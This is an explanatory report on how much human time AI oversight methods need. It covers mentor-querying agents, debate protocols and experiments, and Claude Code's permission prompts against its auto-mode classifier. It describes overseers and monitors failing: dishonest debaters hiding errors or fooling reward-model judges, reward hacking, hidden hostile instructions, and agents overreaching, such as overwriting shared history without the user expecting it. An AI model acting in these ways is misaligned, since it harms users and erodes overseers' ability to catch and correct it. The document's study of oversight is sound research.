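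*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives rates for how often an agent asks for help, beginning with a negative result. If an agent asks on a shrinking share of its steps, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and sets the right action in each one independently, so an answer in one region doesn't help in another. The agent has to guess wherever it has not asked, and the small risks from those guesses add up.

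Real situations are rarely that unhelpful. The positive results assume that the mentor follows a policy simple enough to learn, and that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent can then ask whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor endorsed the action it is considering. It also asks at random times, to learn the mentor's policy. In the improved version by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the number of queries over T steps grows as

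T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The 2024 algorithm had the steeper exponent (4n+1)/(4n+2).

With one dimension, the 2025 exponent is 3/4, so a million steps need about 32,000 queries if one ignores the constants in the formula. With ten dimensions, they need about 534,000. At an assumed 30 seconds per answer, that is 260 hours of a mentor's time with one dimension and 4,400 with ten. With ten dimensions, the agent asks for help on 53% of its first million steps and still on 39% of its first billion, so although it becomes self-sufficient in the mathematical sense, the share of steps that need a mentor falls very slowly.

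Each added dimension sharply increases the number of examples the agent needs, because familiar examples have to cover the space of situations. Halving the distance that counts as "similar" doubles the number of examples needed in one dimension, but multiplies it by about a thousand in ten dimensions. The agent therefore has to accept looser similarity, which could make each mistake worse. It compensates by asking more questions at random to make fewer mistakes.

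These figures are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so a better algorithm might need less human help. The similarity assumption also needs to hold for only one way of describing situations, possibly a compact one. The agent doesn't need to know that description, only how far its current situation is from the nearest familiar one. If the situations an agent faces vary in only a few ways that matter, the estimated need for human help is much lower, but nobody has shown that this is true for an agent working on the open internet.

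Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a newer method that avoids the dependence on dimensions. They give the agent steady rewards between 0 and 1 but have it believe that a very large negative reward is possible. Once the agent expects to do well, it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold. It also hands over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that it can learn good strategies it would not have tried on its own.

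The first million steps include at most about 15,000 random handovers. A handover at step t lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. With γ at 0.99, a common setting that makes roughly the next hundred steps count most, a handover around the millionth step lasts about 230 steps, and the agent then acts alone for about 100. The mentor is therefore in control about 70% of the time at that stage, and about a quarter of the time around the billionth step. Ebtekar and Cohen allow the mentor to be a trusted AI system. With handovers this frequent and long, it would almost have to be one. Their agent is also an idealization that no computer can run exactly.

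### Robots that people correct as they learn

Roboticists have cut the human effort to minutes, but they mostly use human takeovers to speed up learning and free stuck robots, and they can tolerate some failures during training. In HIL-SERL, a system published in 2025 and widely used as a starting point, a person watches a robot learn and can take the controls at any moment.

In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used takeovers of this kind to teach a simulated robot arm to fit a window into a wall opening with two millimeters to spare on each side. An operator first recorded 50 demonstrations by remote control. During three hours of further training, the operator took over when the window was about to jam. These takeovers totaled 12 minutes when the robot started near the opening and 15 minutes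 when it had to pick up the window first. In both cases, by the end of training, the robot fitted the window every time without help.

The twelve minutes include only the time spent steering, though. The operator has to follow the robot's progress to know when to take over, so the attention needed is closer to the full three hours, plus the time for the 50 demonstrations. In terms of the Atari formula, the operator still processes every observation but acts on only a few. The window was also simulated, so cracking it would have done no real damage.

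With physical robots, people steered for a larger share of the time. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack and to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. Under a standard method, a person was in control for 25.2% of training steps on the first task and 23.8% on the second. Their method reduced these shares to 18.1% and 10.7%, and the robot also succeeded more often. The percentages exclude the supervisor's work resetting the bottle and backpack by hand between attempts.

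In the same project, eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely supervised simulated robots on three tasks. The researchers scored each correction with a reference model that estimates how close the robot is to success. The human's action was better than the robot's proposed action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. People tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while, not necessarily right when the robot made a bad move.

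This is a problem for any method that treats the human's action as the right answer. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the robot a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, so that it tries similar actions and keeps the ones that work. The finding is less worrying for blocking catastrophes, because the replacement action has to be safe but doesn't have to make progress. But a Blocker also copies its overseer's judgment of what is dangerous, and in Road Runner a few wrong labels among 20,000 were enough for the agent to get past the Blocker.

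## Debate: how many human judgments the proposals assume

Preference training and blocking both rely on a person who can tell good output from bad by looking at it. That fails when the output is a 100-page policy analysis or a change to a program the person only half understands. Debate between two AI systems is meant for such cases.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debate. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training reinforces the behavior that wins.

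Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one system has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither system lists everything relevant to the choice. A system that changes its answer partway through, for example to Hawaii, loses.

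The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and one debate follows a single branch. If both sides argue well, that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who cannot evaluate Go moves can still learn which of two professionals is stronger by seeing who wins. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim and leave for experiments to test.

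### What a debate lets a limited judge decide

A judge working alone can answer only the questions they have time to work out. If an AI system proposes solutions, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but feasible to check, such as a sudoku. Debate extends this to questions whose answers would take the judge too long even to check.

One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the task is to count the primes below a billion, which is too many numbers for a judge to test. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks that the counts add up and tests that one number. Doubling the range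 adds only one round.

In general, a debate judge with limited time can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and it replaces the human judge with an algorithm that never errs. Irving and colleagues therefore present the result as an analogy.

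### How many judgments one debate needs

The 2018 proposal includes no estimate of how many human judgments debate would need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted them in their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, for honest debaters with realistic computing power. In one protocol, one debater writes out every step of its work, the other names one step that it says is wrong, and a person checks that step, so the number of questions for the person can stay constant however long the work is.

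Making a computation longer only slightly increases the number of bits needed to locate the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper on how many bits a judge must read proves a limit of about 23 bits for a computation built from a million logic gates. Twenty of those bits give the location of the alleged error, and three are enough to check the gate there. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how questions about human values would change the number of bits the judge must read.

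Human judgments vary, so the 2023 protocol for human judges works with probabilities. Its example is a system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods and estimates a 75% probability that a person would call the flaw clear. If Bob objects, human raters vote on the question, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

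One disputed step can therefore take a whole poll. By ordinary polling arithmetic, about 70 raters can place the share within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 290 can place it within five. The proof needs much greater precision. The tolerance in the protocol is about 1/(600K), where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to human judgment. If the probability of each human answer shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. With K at 1, the number of answers needed for the one disputed step is

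192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

These constants were chosen to make a proof work, and a tighter analysis would shrink them. But even a simple poll accurate to 1/600 takes around 350,000 answers. The number is constant in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it does grow with K². In the worst case, K is as large as the number of steps, and checking every step directly would take fewer human judgments. A real project would surely accept a looser tolerance, but it would then lose the proof's guarantee.

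The guarantee is only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. That can be enough for training, where random errors average out over many debates. But anyone who wanted 95% confidence in a single answer would have to repeat the debate about 65 times and take the majority verdict.

The debaters must be able to write out a checkable argument and predict how people would answer any question that comes up. The judge's errors must also be random. In the mathematics, human judgment defines the right answer, so disagreement between raters averages out, but a misconception that most of them share counts as true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is reliably wrong about some questions, and a system trained to win debates would be rewarded for finding those questions.

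Writing out the whole argument can also take a lot of work. For a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The alternative is to split claims into parts, as in the prime-counting example, but this lets a dishonest debater hide an error among the parts. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both systems can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so both know that one of her claims is false. Bob would have to factor the number to find out which one, and that can be practically impossible. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in early debate experiments as well as in theory.

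Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, get around the problem by no longer requiring Bob to find the error. He estimates the probability that each part is true, and Alice earns a reward by showing that one of his estimates is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob spreads his doubt over all the parts, and Alice has little to challenge. Otherwise she picks a part and splits it further, until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. A dispute over a large code change might come down to which version of a library the company is running, something a person can check without understanding the rest.

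Each of these debates ends with one question to a person, and longer computations require more rounds between the systems but no more human judgments. An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answer to every part and her conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. If it does, the protocol may reject a true argument, but it still doesn't reward false ones on average. The first version of the paper defined this stability condition wrongly, which broke the main theorem, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

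### Experiments with human judges

The theorems assume good human judgment, so researchers have tested it separately. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people, most from a university debate team, act as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, and the judge had to answer a question about it using only their arguments and short quotations from the story. Judges also consulted a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and in 74% of the consultations. With GPT-4 arguing instead of people, debate had no advantage over consultation (78% against 80%).

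Ending debates early to save time seems to have made judges somewhat less accurate. They lost a few points for every extra round they requested. In a third of the debates they judged wrongly, they had stopped after one round or right after changing their minds, and in 38%, they had missed a clear argument from the honest side.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with AI debaters and the same kind of question. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Accuracy was 60% without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with debate. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the finished transcript, so a judge can do the job in one sitting.

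The whole project produced 6,476 judgments in just over 1,000 hours, or a little over nine minutes each. The transcripts were at most 900 words long, which takes less than four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Discarding debate judgments made with less than 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% but kept only 65% of the questions. At that rate, each usable judgment takes about 14 minutes.

Judges in those experiments had no prior opinion about the stories, whereas *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers people who already had opinions about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains for people who held mainstream views and for skeptics. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people, who each judged one case. About half started with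 a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

| Experiment | Judges | Judgments | Accuracy without help | With one adviser | With debate | Minutes per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | 154 debates between people | About 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% | About 10, estimated |
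| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 953 in the final test | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 9, calculated |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | 507 | 41% | 49% | 58% | About 6, estimated |

The estimated times assume that judges spent the same time per word as in the Khan experiment. Transcripts were about 1,000 words in the 2023 experiment and at most 600 in the 2026 one.

The drop from 88% to 58% probably has more to do with evidence than with the judges. In the Khan experiment, a tool confirmed that quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues expect that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The 2026 debaters had no such tool, and many of their judges began with a false belief. Most real disputes probably fall between these two cases, since only some of the facts are easy to look up.

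Using several judges helps but multiplies the work. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy reached 65.3%. Group discussions of three to ten minutes after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after), so a project with several judges should probably have them vote separately.

### Why so many studies use AI judges

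The first debate experiment used no human judges. Irving and colleagues thought the language models of 2018 were too weak for real debates, so they used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that received only the pixels the two debaters revealed. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Researchers now replace human judges with AI mainly because of the number of judgments needed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 project that used weak language models as judges to compare debate with other methods across many tasks. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges, which would have taken people about 7,500 hours at six minutes each. In training, a judge also has to keep up with the system being trained. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive and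 often offline, meaning they are produced separately from the training run.

Some researchers also choose a weak judge on purpose. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, used a weaker model to judge a stronger one, to imitate people overseeing a system more capable than themselves. Debate reduced reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task well. But the researchers think debaters trained this way will hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

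AI judges are a poor guide to how well people would judge debates. In the Carro experiments without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance. In Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, AI judges were 76% accurate and people were 88% accurate. A project that relies on AI judges would have to test the model it uses.

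### From one debate to a training run

As with other kinds of oversight, the human hours in a training run equal the number of debates times the share judged by a person times the time per debate. The theorems limit only the number of judgments each debate needs. If a developer trains a system on 100,000 debates and a person reads every transcript at the pace of the Khan experiment, judging takes about 15,400 hours, or almost eight person-years at 2,000 hours a year. If people judge 1% of the debates, it takes 154 hours, about four weeks for one person. The table adds two cases based on the theory, assuming one minute per answer.

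| What people do in each judged debate | All 100,000 debates | 1% of debates |
|---|---|---|
| One judge reads the whole transcript (9.3 minutes) | 15,400 hours | 154 hours |
| One judge checks the final claim (1 minute) | 1,700 hours | 17 hours |
| 70 raters vote on the final claim (1 minute each) | 117,000 hours | 1,170 hours |

A large company could do all of this. Reading all 100,000 transcripts would take about a fifth of the estimated 71,000 hours spent on Meta's comparisons for Llama 2. But 100,000 debates is a small training run. The 2020 summarizer produced a million scored summaries in training, and reading a million debates would take 154,000 hours.

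Irving and colleagues expected this and proposed having a reward model judge most debates. They argue that judging is easier than debating, so the reward model can be less capable than the debaters and needs less data. They also suggest showing some debates to both the reward model and a person to see how often the two agree. They do not say what share of debates people should judge.

By having people judge 1% of the debates, a developer could measure that agreement to within about two percentage points over the whole run. But agreement can fall as the debaters learn what persuades the reward model. Each tenth of the run contains only 100 human verdicts, which gives a margin of about six points, so a gradual decline late in training would be hard to see. The right share for people to judge depends on how quickly the debaters learn to fool the reward model, which no theorem limits.

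The number of debates can also depend on the length of the task. In prover-estimator debate, ρ (rho) measures how fragile an argument is. If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of changing. The claim that most studies support a drug has a ρ of 4 if two-thirds of them do, because many studies would have to be wrong to reverse it. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that when arguments are split into parts over d levels, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal.

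If Alice splits each claim into ten parts, six times over, she ends up with a million small claims. With ρ at 4, a useful signal takes about 4⁶ = 4,096 debates, each ending in a question to a person. With three more levels, for a billion small claims, it takes about 262,000. If every step has to be correct, ρ is 10, and the six-level case takes about 10⁶ debates, as many as there are small claims. So a longer task can need many more human judgments, even though each debate needs only one. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out constant factors. Splitting claims into more parts would reduce the number of levels, but the bound on Bob's computing effort grows eightfold with each extra part.

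Judging a sample also makes sense only if a few bad actions can't do much damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what a developer would need to show to argue that a system is safe, focuses on settings where it would take many misaligned actions to cause harm. If one action could be disastrous, people would have to judge more than a random sample.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

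A debate judge may know nothing about the subject, whereas *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from people who know a lot about a small part of it. A cardiologist may not be able to diagnose a patient but can often say that the problem isn't the heart. The method uses such answers to measure an AI system's accuracy when no single person knows the correct answers.

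Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one expert's field. For every question, the researchers pick one expert at random and ask whether the answer in that field is correct. A yes gives an ordinary label. A no rules out one answer, and the researchers record whether the AI system avoided it. If q is the share of ruled-out answers that the system avoided, its estimated accuracy is

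accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Random guessing avoids it 75% of the time, so its estimated accuracy is 25%, which is correct.

A "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. To match the precision of one ordinary label, it takes

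1 + (K − 2) / A

rejections, where A is the system's true accuracy. For a system that is right 80% of the time, that means 3.5 rejections with four possible answers and 11 with ten. Matching 1,000 ordinary labels in the ten-answer case would take 11,000 rejections, or about 183 hours at an assumed minute each, spread over ten kinds of specialist. This is a good deal if the alternative is a panel of specialists working through each case together, and sometimes no ordinary labels exist at any price.

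Yin and colleagues tried the approach on medical and financial questions, and used the estimated accuracy to guide an automated search for better AI agents. The approach works only for questions with a fixed list of answers that match the experts' fields, and someone has to find an expert for each field. The experts also have to be right when they say no. The formula multiplies any consistent error in q by K − 1, so with ten possible answers, an error of two percentage points in q becomes 18 points in the estimated accuracy.

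## Permission prompts: what users of a coding agent catch

Judges in the debate experiments spent about six to ten minutes on each decision, but people using a coding agent decide in seconds, usually while trying to get something else done. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented case because Anthropic has published how often users approve, refuse and interrupt its actions, and has tested how many dangerous commands people notice.

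### How the prompts were meant to work

Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, where it can edit files and run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). At launch it could read files freely, but a person had to approve every file change, command and use of the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* mentions a few exceptions for safe commands, such as ones that only display text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, adds that users had to approve reading files outside the folder where the agent started. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the design relied on the typical user being a developer who can read a command and judge what it will do.

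A developer who answers a coding agent's permission prompts has much the same job as the overseer in the Atari experiments. Anthropic estimates that a developer answers dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. At eight seconds each, 100 prompts take about 13 minutes, which looks modest, but they are scattered through the day and the agent waits for each answer. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

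Anthropic reported that users became less attentive within weeks. Its first remedy was a sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent can work largely without interruption. This cut permission prompts by 84%.

### What users did with them

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August they approved 97%, so the refusal rate had more than halved. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one proposed command in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Refusals may also have fallen because newer models propose fewer bad commands.

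Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before it acts. This suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangers, because a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzes about 400,000 sessions, finds that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts mostly concern how to do it. Reading a plan also takes less attention per action, because one plan covers many actions.

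Many users have switched off much of the checking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose tool such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't say whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so either about a quarter or about half of users had exempted almost everything. The share with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the checks.

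Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out what people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

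Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
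| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command that either the person rejected or the classifier flagged would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which limits how well each can cover for the other's mistakes. Testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed. They would have caught about 16 if their chance of refusing a command had been unrelated to the classifier's verdict, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

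Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is well below the 20% floor in Turan's model of a tiring reviewer. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the human decline may reflect who reaches the fiftieth prompt, since testers who click through without reading get there sooner. Anthropic reports no adjustment for this.

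### How far the 13.6% can be trusted

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more code changes. The announcement includes the counts but omits the commands and how Anthropic chose them. If the commands resembled the cases Anthropic used to tune the classifier, the comparison would favor the classifier.

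The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of developers said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A developer whose own files are at risk may well catch more than 13.6%.

Other features of the study probably pushed the rate up. People who know someone is evaluating them tend to pay attention. One dangerous command per session is also probably far more than most users encounter, and rare problems are easier to overlook.

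An independent experiment produced a much higher figure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or eight seconds each.

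Yan's participants had an easier job than developers do. They read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. The actions they allowed weren't necessarily all mistakes, since some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. The 59.6% shows that people can refuse many requests when they understand them and problems are common, but it isn't an estimate of how much developers catch.

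In a second group, a model approved eight of the required actions and sent people only the remaining ten actions, including all seven that were out of bounds. This group blocked 53.9% of the out-of-bounds actions, no more than the group that reviewed everything. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the out-of-bounds actions.

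This is a problem for any scheme that uses a filter to save human attention for the cases that matter. The filter in the second group flagged every bad action, yet people still let nearly half of them through. But a two-minute session is too short to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might help only over a full working day.

### What the classifier does in the user's place

Auto mode avoids the problem by blocking most dangerous actions without asking the user. Anthropic says it automatically allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder, which users can review and undo through the project's saved history. Its classifier checks nearly everything else in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, and it flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The second uses step-by-step reasoning to recheck the flagged actions,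 which lowers the false-positive rate to 0.4%.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. The user has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, reaching the 20-block limit through false alarms alone would take about 5,000 checked actions, so the human time needed falls from one decision per command to almost none.

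In March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent did, or tried to do, more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action, so people do catch these actions in their own work.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a code change may not expect it to overwrite the shared history. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant, while the classifier has to infer it. The experiment with 1,053 testers did not measure that advantage, because the planted commands were dangerous whatever the user had asked for.

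Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers or colleagues depend on. That advice assumes a reviewer far better than the average tester, who caught only 17% even when fresh. Such reviewers surely exist, but the experiment doesn't show how common they are.

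Outside tests of the classifier give such different results that a miss rate for auto mode means little without a description of the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those cases were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be lower. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites another outside test in which auto mode missed as many as 81% of dangerous actions, and 36.8% of actions were outside the classifier's scope.

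### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

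These are real mistakes in real projects, which the experiment lacked. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions in each mode its systems flagged. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have had the same rate of serious harm per session. This is possible because auto mode is meant for longer tasks, and a longer session has more chances to be flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups probably differed in skill and the work they did.

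### The remaining 11%

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepted in August that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode protects against hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, had recorded no successes in 720 such attempts against Claude models running auto mode. The success rate was only 0.09% with the checks bypassed, so most of that protection seems to come from the models and not from the classifier. Willison prefers to run agents without access to anything they could seriously damage.

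The classifier's 11% miss rate matters more as people hand over more work. In the experiment, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116. A user no more attentive than the testers could therefore give the agent almost eight times as much work under auto mode before more dangerous commands got through than with manual approval, provided the work is equally risky. For a careful user who catches 60%, the limit would be 3.6 times as much. Increases of that size are plausible, since auto mode exists to let agents run longer.

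On August 14, 2026, without waiting for outside confirmation, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every plan. Users can still approve each action, but they now have to choose that option, which the documentation suggests for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

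### Whether experienced users supervise less

Many users had stopped approving each action long before the default changed. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to 9% of turns, over a similar range of experience. Anthropic draws the reassuring conclusion that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

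A rough count suggests that users say no about as often as before, but more often by interrupting the agent than by refusing a prompt. A typical session has about four turns of around ten actions each, so 100 sessions contain about 400 turns and 4,000 actions. Raising the interruption rate from 5% to 9% of turns adds about 16 interruptions. If 20 more of those sessions run without approvals, users no longer see prompts for up to 800 actions. Assuming half of those actions would have needed approval and users refuse 3% to 7% of prompts, that removes about 12 to 28 refusals.

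Per action, however, interruptions may be falling as users gain experience. Anthropic found that a message from a novice sets off about five actions, while one from an expert sets off about 12. If newcomers resemble the novices and long-time users the experts, interruptions fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. The match is loose because "expert" here refers to knowledge of the task, not time spent with Claude Code. Still, the technology news site The Decoder had reason to write, more skeptically, that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

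Interruptions also serve a different purpose from approvals. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption usually comes after an action has begun, which is soon enough to fix a bad edit but too late to stop a message already sent. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions on its API are irreversible, so watching and interrupting could work for nearly all actions and still fail for those that most need to be prevented.

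It is also hard to keep watching an agent that works for a long time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, up from about 25 minutes in the autumn. The study doesn't show how many users were still looking at the screen.

People are involved less often in complex tasks. On the programming interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes identified a human role where there was none. Anthropic says involvement falls because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

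In Claude Code, the agent makes up some of the difference by stopping to ask questions. It does this more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops help when the agent is unsure, but they do little to prevent the overeager actions that the classifier targets, because in those cases the agent sees no reason to ask.

There are simpler explanations for the rise in interruptions. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings at the time also pushed new users toward approving each action, and someone who has just refused a command has less need to interrupt. The comparison may also be partly between different kinds of people. The auto-approval data covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged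 about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with less checking from the start.

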